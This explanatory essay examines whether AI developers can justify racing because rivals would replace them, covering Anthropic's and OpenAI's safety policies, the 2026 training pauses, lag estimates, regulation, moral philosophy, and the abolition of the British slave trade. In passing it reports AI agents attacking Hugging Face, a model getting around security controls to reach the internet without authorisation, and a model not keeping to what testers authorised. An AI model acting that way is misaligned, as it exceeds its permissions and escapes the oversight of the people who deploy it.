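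The later versions also change what counts as highly capable. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but obstacles slow it down by as much.

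The research organisation METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the speed-up came from AI help, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's estimate resembles the policy's second test, but for that test Anthropic looks at capabilities as a whole and compares their rate of improvement with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI.

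### OpenAI's clause

In its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of the RSP, OpenAI has since April 2025 reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and announce the change publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

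This is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to its new policy, because a rival has to act first. OpenAI must also stay more careful than the rival, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet that requirement. The condition about overall risk would prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

Both companies assume that a second dangerous model adds little once a first one exists. This can be true for deliberate misuse, since a criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model gains less from a second model of the same quality. The assumption works poorly for accidents, because each model that its developer can't control is a separate danger, and a rival's careless training doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape. Most of the incidents that alarmed the industry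 in 2026 were accidents of this kind.

### The reasons for the change, and the objections

Some of Anthropic's other reasons for rewriting its policy had little to do with rivals. One was that its tests were inconclusive. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they could help anyone make a weapon, and laboratory trials take so long that better models are available before the results are in. Politicians had also become more interested in winning the AI race than in safety, and Anthropic feared that one company could not meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

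Under the old policy, a company that couldn't provide the required safeguards would have had to stop. Being unable to provide them is therefore a reason to change the policy only if stopping would be worse than continuing without them, and Anthropic needs the replacement argument to show that it would be. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

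The company could have appeared to keep its old promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. To its credit, it considered this option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

If Anthropic thinks the AI industry is creating a high level of risk, and it justifies its own conduct partly by the risks that others create anyway, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Since April the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

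These rules require Anthropic to make its argument publicly so that others can check it, which few tobacco or oil companies ever had to do. But Anthropic's comparison with its rivals depends on what it knows about their precautions, and much of that information is secret.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a more basic objection. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that this encourages others to do the same. If the industry's best safety practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. He also points out that Anthropic could set an example without being in the lead.

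*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes part of this, accepting that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei thinks a leader has more influence on other companies, but that a company in second place would still have some. In the break-even calculation, he is claiming that the harm Anthropic prevents elsewhere is greater than its entry effect. His evidence is mostly about recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Zvi likes this but worries that applicants may exaggerate how much they care about safety to get hired.

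### What companies held back in 2026

Several times in 2026, developers held back models or stopped training without waiting for others to agree. The table lists the main cases. Its last column gives releases from around the same time, which don't by themselves show that anyone was filling a gap.

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | What rivals released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
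| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | No general release planned | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | xAI's Grok 4.6, a test model from DeepSeek |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
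| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Public release planned for October | Shelved | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |

A developer loses less ground to rivals by holding back a release than by holding back training. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave the model only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic lost sales, but it didn't fall behind, because it could still use the model and train better ones. Amodei's worry that careless developers would set the pace hardly applies to a decision like this.

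Other companies followed this example to some extent. In September OpenAI limited the most powerful cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Fear of losing customers to a less careful rival did not stop them, though both had their own reasons to be careful, since a company whose model helps criminals break into banks will face lawsuits and angry governments.

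OpenAI's September decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also about release. The model had not reliably kept to what testers authorised it to do. OpenAI stopped the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Gray Swan's later comparison of models includes a GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap in OpenAI's product line was probably short.

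Companies give up more when they pause training. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It was responding to an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic announced a narrower pause on 31 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, but it may not have been following OpenAI, because it had its own incidents to deal with.

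OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after a model got around its security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said this pause had a "real competitive cost". Claude Opus 5.5 came out that week and Gemini 4 Argon about a week later, but their developers must have trained them long before and would have released them whether or not OpenAI had paused.

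To replace OpenAI's lost work, a competitor would have had to do something extra because OpenAI had stopped, such as buying the computing time OpenAI wasn't using or bringing forward a training run. There is no public evidence that anyone did. The pauses were short, and companies plan large training runs months ahead, so competitors had little time to react. These cases show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without an obvious disaster, but they are poor evidence about what would happen if it stopped for a year.

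Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay in November either. WPXI reports that its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news could have moved the price, and a six-week delay that made the company look responsible may have been good publicity. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors won't tolerate any restraint.

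### How quickly rivals catch up

The effect of a longer pause depends on how far behind the next company is. Suppose the leader is about to build a model with some dangerous ability, and its nearest rival will build an equivalent one *L* months later. If the leader stops for *P* months and then continues as before, and the rival doesn't change its plans, the dangerous ability arrives later by

the smaller of *P* and *L*

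If the rival is three months behind, a six-week pause by the leader delays the ability by the full six weeks, and the leader still gets there first. A one-year pause delays it by only three months, and the rival is then ahead for nine months. The replacement rate is therefore zero for any pause shorter than the lead. A company that isn't in the lead can't delay when the ability first appears by pausing, though it can still reduce the number of companies that have it.

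WPXI quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Independent estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, are similar. They use a capability index that combines many test results. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

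An average over many tests can hide a larger lead in one dangerous field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checks whether they can carry out a simulated attack on a company's computer network from start to finish. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first to succeed, in April 2026, and a few weeks later the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as exceptional, but its lead over OpenAI in this ability was very short.

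A lead of weeks gives software companies little time to repair their systems. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could filter requests and ban users who tried to misuse it. A downloadable model would be a worse replacement because users can remove its safeguards. The time until a downloadable model catches up is the better measure of how long a restricted release gives defenders.

### What a short lag leaves out

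People who think restraint is useless often cite gaps like these. They argue that if a rival is only three months behind, the world would have had the same technology three months later without the leader. But the rival might have taken much longer on its own.

Followers learn from a leader's successes, as other companies did from GPT-3. They also hire its employees and can train their own models on its models' answers, a practice called distillation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling models without permission, and stronger protection against theft. He therefore accepts that some of the competition he worries about depends on American companies' work.

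The lag between a leader's release and a follower's can understate how much the leader's early exit would have delayed the technology. Suppose a follower releases its model three months after the leader but would have needed a year without the leader's example. The leader's exit would then have delayed the technology by twelve months. The lag can also overstate the delay, because if the leader had never existed, its researchers and computers might have gone to the follower, which could then have finished sooner than it did.

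Mythos Preview is a better test of the argument than most cases because few people could use it. Training a new model takes much longer than a few weeks, so OpenAI had no time to copy it and must already have been close to the same result. That supports Anthropic's view that others would build such systems anyway, but it shows only what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped in the spring of 2026. By then the two companies had been competing for five years, and neither would have reached that point when it did without the other.

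The lag is therefore more useful for judging a pause than for judging the decision to found a company, because a company that pauses can at least stop teaching its rivals anything new.

### How developers have treated binding rules

An early test of how AI companies would act was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to his company xAI. Anthropic first asked legislators to let the state act only after harm had occurred, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

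In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law that requires developers to publish their safety policies. That year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

On this record, Anthropic does better than OpenAI on the conduct test, but its support for regulation has required little sacrifice so far. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so SB 53 mostly required its rivals to do the same. Its attempt to weaken SB 1047 is less consistent with its argument, because a law that lets the government act only after a catastrophe would do little to restrain the careless developers Anthropic fears.

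OpenAI changed its position in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national rules. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the two wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than let humanity lose control of its future, and asked other developers to promise the same.

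Part of that proposal would help with a problem both companies have. Anthropic often can't tell whether its rivals are safe enough for its promises to apply, and OpenAI complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing other laboratories' standards. If each company will slow down only when it knows the others are careful, and none of them can find out, they may all continue even if all would prefer to stop. OpenAI plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this information is commercially sensitive. Rivals could then see how far ahead it is, though not how well it controls its models.

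Musk has been harder to judge. He supported SB 1047, and he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't back any particular policy, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build more infrastructure and develop its models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. His position is at least consistent, since he doesn't claim to want everyone to stop building what Meta is building.

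### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

The September call that Musk endorsed was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei said two things had persuaded him the industry was moving too fast. First, companies had begun using AI to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too quick for anyone to control. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a similar but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

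He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises.
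- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law might get in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic promised evaluators access without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zvi says that neither company has fully kept its promise, because both want to protect their trade secrets and have given evaluators less access than employees have. Even so, METR used this kind of access to find that Anthropic had doubled its speed, an unflattering result for a company whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

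Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown can help the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up. That is a good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

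Governments were less enthusiastic about Amodei's proposal than his competitors were. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had made the Chinese reaction more likely by calling for cooperation while also supporting tighter controls on the chips China can buy.

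In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing by government or licensed outsiders, and let evaluators in. The government could block a model that was too dangerous. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Both would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals, so they count in Anthropic's favour under the conduct test.

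Anthropic also took two steps alone. It put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay in pretraining (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

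The RSP probably didn't require the six-week delay either. Amodei says Anthropic's rivals are only months behind, and they can't all show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, so neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply. So in November Anthropic did something it had declined to promise in February. It could do so because the delay was shorter than the leads Amodei described, especially the lead over China. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

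### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, welcomed these steps but thought they would achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much each step would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
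|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these median estimates are very uncertain. The case with the longer wait is also generous, since it assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and then train a better model in January than they could have in November. A waiting period has more effect because it keeps the newest model out of that research.

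Amodei called the six weeks a substantial concession. Both he and Lifland can be right, because a company loses sales for every week a product is late, even if its research hardly slows. But restraint that costs Anthropic money without slowing the technology doesn't give society much time to prepare. It also gives a careless rival less of an opening than the replacement argument suggests.

The larger disagreement is about China. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, which would remove that objection. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out.

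Lifland argues that researchers need many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone can't be enough. The group wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Supporters of this conditional pause accept that China might fill the gap, but they would stop before knowing whether it will.

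## Whether to stop even if others would go on

Even if a less careful actor would fill the gap, it isn't obvious that carrying on is right. Few people would excuse a hired killer because his client would otherwise have hired a crueller one, but many would forgive a doctor who took a post in a brutal prison to keep a worse doctor out of it. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1970s, and in the autumn of 2026 people who fear advanced AI had much the same argument about its developers.

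### A chemist and a weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting the children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on regardless and the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would push the research faster. He is recommending George partly because that man's zeal worries him.

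Utilitarians judge an act by how much it adds to everyone's well-being, so on these facts they would tell George to take the job. Williams doubts that this is the right answer. He objects even more to how easily utilitarians reach it, because they treat George's opposition to the weapons as one more feeling to weigh against his family's income and the other man's zeal.

Their reasoning depends on what Williams calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George would be to blame for the extra weapons if he turned down the job. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, and that our deepest commitments are part of who we are. If George has to drop his commitments whenever someone else's plans change the calculation, he loses what Williams means by integrity.

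Williams accepted that it could sometimes be right to do something terrible to prevent something worse. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should, though he didn't find it as obvious as utilitarians do. Jim would save nineteen people within minutes, and the villagers are begging him to accept. George's job, by contrast, would last for years, and how much good it did would depend on how fast another man would have worked, which George could only guess.

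One answer from consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, is that the people the weapons might kill have no reason to care about George's integrity. If he opposes the weapons for their sake, he serves that commitment better by slowing the research from inside than by refusing the job. Williams could reply that opposing something normally includes not spending one's working life on it, though that would matter little to the people the weapons killed.

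Another answer adds consequences that the older chemist left out. George can slow the research only by achieving less than the other man would have, but he must still do well enough to keep the job. He would also spend years among colleagues who believe in the work and decide on his promotion, and he might come to agree with them.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton defended a consequentialism that doesn't ask people to calculate before every decision. Someone may do more good over a lifetime by having firm commitments, even if they occasionally lead to a worse result. Refusing all weapons work could be such a commitment. It would protect George from a likely mistake, since everyone in a harmful industry has a motive to believe that somebody else would be worse.

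The replacement argument is stronger for George than for an AI company. The laboratory has a fixed number of posts, so it doesn't grow because he joins, and there is no entry effect. He also does good by working slowly, whereas Anthropic says its influence depends on being among the leading developers, so it has to do the dangerous work about as fast as the rivals it worries about.

### When one refusal changes nothing

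Jonathan Glover began *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) with a similar weapons scientist, who could say truthfully that many equally good scientists would take his place. Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He thought that claim was mistaken, and imagined a hundred hungry bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice one missing bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, but the villagers still go hungry.

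Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of the noticeable harm it contributes to. The same reasoning applies to a small coal mine's effect on the world price of coal.

The bandits would have a better excuse if another gang were waiting to eat whatever they left, because going without would then leave no more food for the people they robbed. Glover accepted that this excuse can be sound if only results count, but thought people who use it tend to forget side effects. Refusing can make it easier for the next person to refuse, and accepting can make the work look respectable. He also discussed the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that lies may come into the world but should not come through me. Glover saw its appeal but was wary of people who keep to it however much that harms others.

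William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave replaceability its most positive treatment in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that people who want to help others often do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary than by working for a charity. The charity would have hired someone nearly as good, but whoever would otherwise have taken the well-paid job probably wouldn't have donated much. MacAskill extended this to careers that some people consider immoral. Suppose a banker's work does 10 units of harm, a substitute's would do 9, and the banker's donations prevent 4. The world is then 3 units better off with the banker in the job.

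This doesn't carry over easily to AI companies. The banker does good by donating, and he could donate money from any job. Anthropic's safety research and its influence on rules come largely from building the kind of system it fears, so the benefit is hard to get without the harm. The few people who can lead the training of the largest models may also be hard to replace.

Comparing an act with what would have happened anyway can't settle blame either. If two killers are each ready to shoot the same man, he would die even if one of them stayed at home, but the one who shoots him still murders him. MacAskill and Todd were later more cautious, and in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job in order to do more good?* they advised against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater than the harm.

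Felix Pinkert, in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015), asks what goes wrong when every member of a group has the same excuse. Suppose two factories dump waste into a lake, and either one's waste is enough to kill all the fish. Neither owner can save the fish by stopping alone, so each can correctly say that stopping would cost money and achieve nothing. If the right act is the one with the best results given what others do, both owners act rightly by continuing to dump, even though they could easily have saved the fish by stopping together.

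Pinkert's solution is to require each owner both to do what is best in the actual situation and to be willing to stop if the other did. Suppose both owners dump waste today, but one of them would stop if the other did. Only the owner who would keep dumping regardless has no defence. Even two willing owners may go on dumping, though, if neither knows that the other is willing.

Protesters made a similar demand of AI companies on 21 March 2026, asking each to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. According to *Open Thread 424*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers left Google DeepMind out of the protest because Demis Hassabis had informally agreed to something like this. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new Responsible Scaling Policy contained no explicit commitment.

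A company that carries on only because others would replace it should find it easy to promise to stop if all the others agree to stop, because the promise requires nothing of it until they do. It might reasonably want to know first how anyone would check that the others had stopped, but that is a reason to negotiate over inspections rather than to withhold the promise.

### Britain gives up the slave trade

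When the House of Commons debated ending Britain's slave trade on 2 April 1792, opponents made the replacement argument that other nations would take over the trade. The prime minister, William Pitt, asked how anyone would ever end "this enormous evil" if every nation waited for all the others to agree. He said foreigners could use the same excuse with more justice, since Britain was more deeply involved than any of them and had refused to stop. If Britain continued, he argued, it would give other countries a reason to do the same and so share responsibility for what they did, rather than pass its own guilt to them.

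Pitt argued that a country can't escape moral blame by pointing to its competitors, and he predicted that others would look to Britain's example. In 1792 the Commons voted only for gradual abolition, which the House of Lords then held up, and Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807. By then war had almost destroyed the French and Dutch trades, and the United States had decided to ban the import of slaves from January 1808, so Britain was less alone than it would have been in 1792.

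The table gives estimates, in thousands, of the number of people carried away from Africa by ships under different flags. The estimates come from SlaveVoyages, a database of Atlantic slaving voyages.

| Period | British | Portuguese and Brazilian | Spanish | French | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 749 | 673 | 6 | 433 | 2,009 |
| 1801–1825 | 284 | 1,161 | 168 | 136 | 1,877 |
| 1826–1850 | 0 | 1,300 | 401 | 68 | 1,771 |
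| 1851–1866 | 0 | 9 | 216 | 0 | 226 |

Pitt's opponents were right that others would carry on the slave trade. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried nearly twice as many enslaved people in 1826–1850 as in 1776–1800, and the Spanish trade, mainly to Cuba, grew from almost nothing. The total number carried by all countries' ships fell by only 12% between those periods.

A crude estimate of the replacement rate counts all the growth in other countries' slave trade as replacement. Ships under other flags carried about 511,000 more enslaved people in 1826–1850 than in 1776–1800, while British ships carried 749,000 fewer, which gives a rate of 68%. This may be too high, because Brazilian coffee planters and Cuban sugar planters would have bought many of these people whatever Britain did. It may also be too low, because France lost its richest slave colony, Saint-Domingue, to a revolution between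 the two periods, and the resulting fall in French trade offset some of the growth elsewhere.

If foreign traders replaced 68% of Britain's slave trade, they would have had to do 47% more harm per captive before Britain's withdrawal made things worse. British law had limited crowding on slave ships since 1788, so some foreign ships were probably worse. But most of the harm came from enslavement itself, which was the same whichever country's ship carried the captives.

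Foreign traders did not fully replace Britain in the slave trade, partly because Britain had stopped buying captives as well as carrying them. Its Caribbean colonies could no longer legally get new captives from foreign traders, who remained free to supply the colonies' competitors in Cuba and Brazil. Those competitors went on to sell more sugar.

Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. The navy kept a squadron off West Africa, which captured roughly 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Britain paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 in connection with treaties to restrict the trade. Brazil had promised to end its trade by 1830 but hardly enforced the ban until 1850, when British warships seized slave ships in its harbours and Brazil's government passed a stricter law. The number of captives arriving in Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about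 3,000 in 1851. The trade to Cuba ended in the late 1860s.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade took about 5,000 British lives and almost 2% of national income a year. Pitt had been too optimistic about the power of example, since most of the other large slave-trading countries stopped only under pressure. But Britain could hardly have searched other countries' ships for slaves while its own merchants were still trading in slaves, so it had to stop first.

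After Britain banned its own slave trade, it used its navy to stop other countries' slave ships. An AI company that stops has no similar power over its rivals. The United States could put more pressure on others because it influences the supply of advanced chips. The harm also differs. Each person spared from the slave ships was a gain, however many others were taken. But if the danger from AI is a single catastrophe that kills everyone, a rival that causes it does all of the harm, and the company that stopped has only delayed it.

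### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Alexander (2026) started that year's dispute on 31 October with *Against SURA*, which divides plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Under Plan A, campaigners work for a global pause, preferably lasting decades, so that researchers have time to make AI safe. Plan C applies if they fail. The companies that take the danger seriously would then agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over everyone else allows. They would spend that time on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and release a superintelligence just before a careless competitor could.

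If the careful companies are six months ahead, they have six months for this research. Alexander wants them to use that time at the end because AI close to superintelligence could then help with the research. He admits that this is dangerous. Anthropic's current promise to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead is a version of the same idea.

Alexander opposes a view he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which he defines as having no plan for what happens if others keep racing. On this view, worried companies must stop even if their competitors don't, worried employees must quit even if they do safety work for the best company, and a worried country must restrict AI even if others won't. Alexander supports working for Plan A, but he thinks SURA would use up the careful companies' lead, and with it the chance of carrying out Plan C, without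 making a global pause much more likely, if at all.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied that anyone who builds something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He rejected outright the defence that someone else would do it anyway. But he agreed that a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives therefore depend on something like Plan C. He called this Alexander's best point. Unlike Alexander, he expected a few more resignations and public warnings to help both plans, if they were reasonable. He also denied that most people in this community believe in SURA as Alexander defines it.

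Much of their disagreement is about how well Plan C would work. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% and gave a really good version of the plan a better than 90% chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz was less certain than Habryka, but saw several ways the risk could exceed 90%. The research might fail, the companies might carry it out badly, or people might make disastrous use of AI that did what they wanted.

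Neither Alexander's 90% nor Habryka's scepticism has much evidence behind it, since nobody has tried to align a superintelligence. If Alexander is right, leaving the field to a careless company would give up a good chance of survival. If Habryka is right, the careful company would probably fail too, so there is much less to lose by stopping.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops research on making its models more capable, moves the staff to safety or products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody else joins. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and adjust the definition as others joined. That is much easier than first agreeing on a definition with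 every competitor.

Alexander prefers deals in which companies promise to stop if others do. Irving doesn't think such a promise would be easier to obtain than an immediate pause. Stopping its own training run is a simpler decision for a company than keeping a conditional promise, which requires acting on ambiguous evidence about what competitors are doing and how they will react. He doesn't think companies usually act on that kind of evidence.

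His own plan doesn't avoid the problem, because the company still has to decide whether others have joined. A competitor might announce a pause in large training runs but continue the research that would make the next run more effective. People who were losing money every week would have to judge whether that counted as joining. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining was simpler because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment.

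Supporters of stopping first also expect a company's sacrifice to change other people's minds. The LessWrong proposal *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* describes a scenario in which Anthropic pauses for three months, lets outsiders check that it has, and asks other companies to join it in safety research. It predicts enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a frontier ai company should shut down* argues that politicians could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because it thought its product might cause human extinction.

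A permanent closure would be more convincing than a short pause because the owners would lose more. It would also end the company's research, and the company could no longer threaten to start again. It is uncertain whether governments would respond. They did little to slow AI after the pauses of 2026, but those pauses were much smaller.

### Plan C and racing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says Plan C and the openly nationalist case for winning the AI race "amount to basically the exact same thing" in practice. Supporters of both think that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good people, and that they should therefore build it as fast as they can.

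Buterin appeals to Alexander's earlier writing about symmetric and asymmetric weapons. An asymmetric weapon, such as a good argument, works better for the side that is right, while a symmetric one, such as violence, works equally well for everyone. Racing for a lead is symmetric. A Chinese developer who distrusts American companies could adopt Plan C word for word, and the more developers do so, the shorter everyone's lead becomes. Buterin, who claims only medium confidence in his views, thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way.

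He is too quick to treat the two plans as identical, since Plan C ends with a pause and ordinary racing doesn't. But for years before that pause, companies would behave the same way under either plan, so outsiders couldn't tell which one they were following. Companies following Plan C would then have to give up their lead just as it became most valuable. A company could make Plan C more believable by saying beforehand what would trigger the pause and letting outsiders check that the pause had begun.

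*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander said he preferred a general pause or, failing that, a pause among the most worried companies. If both failed, he saw no reason to press the better side to surrender. He dislikes much about American politics but still supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert, and he wouldn't want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

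Pace thinks other comparisons fit better. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arms itself to seize power first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, an AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its rival is building one and its own staff are more upstanding and slightly better at safety.

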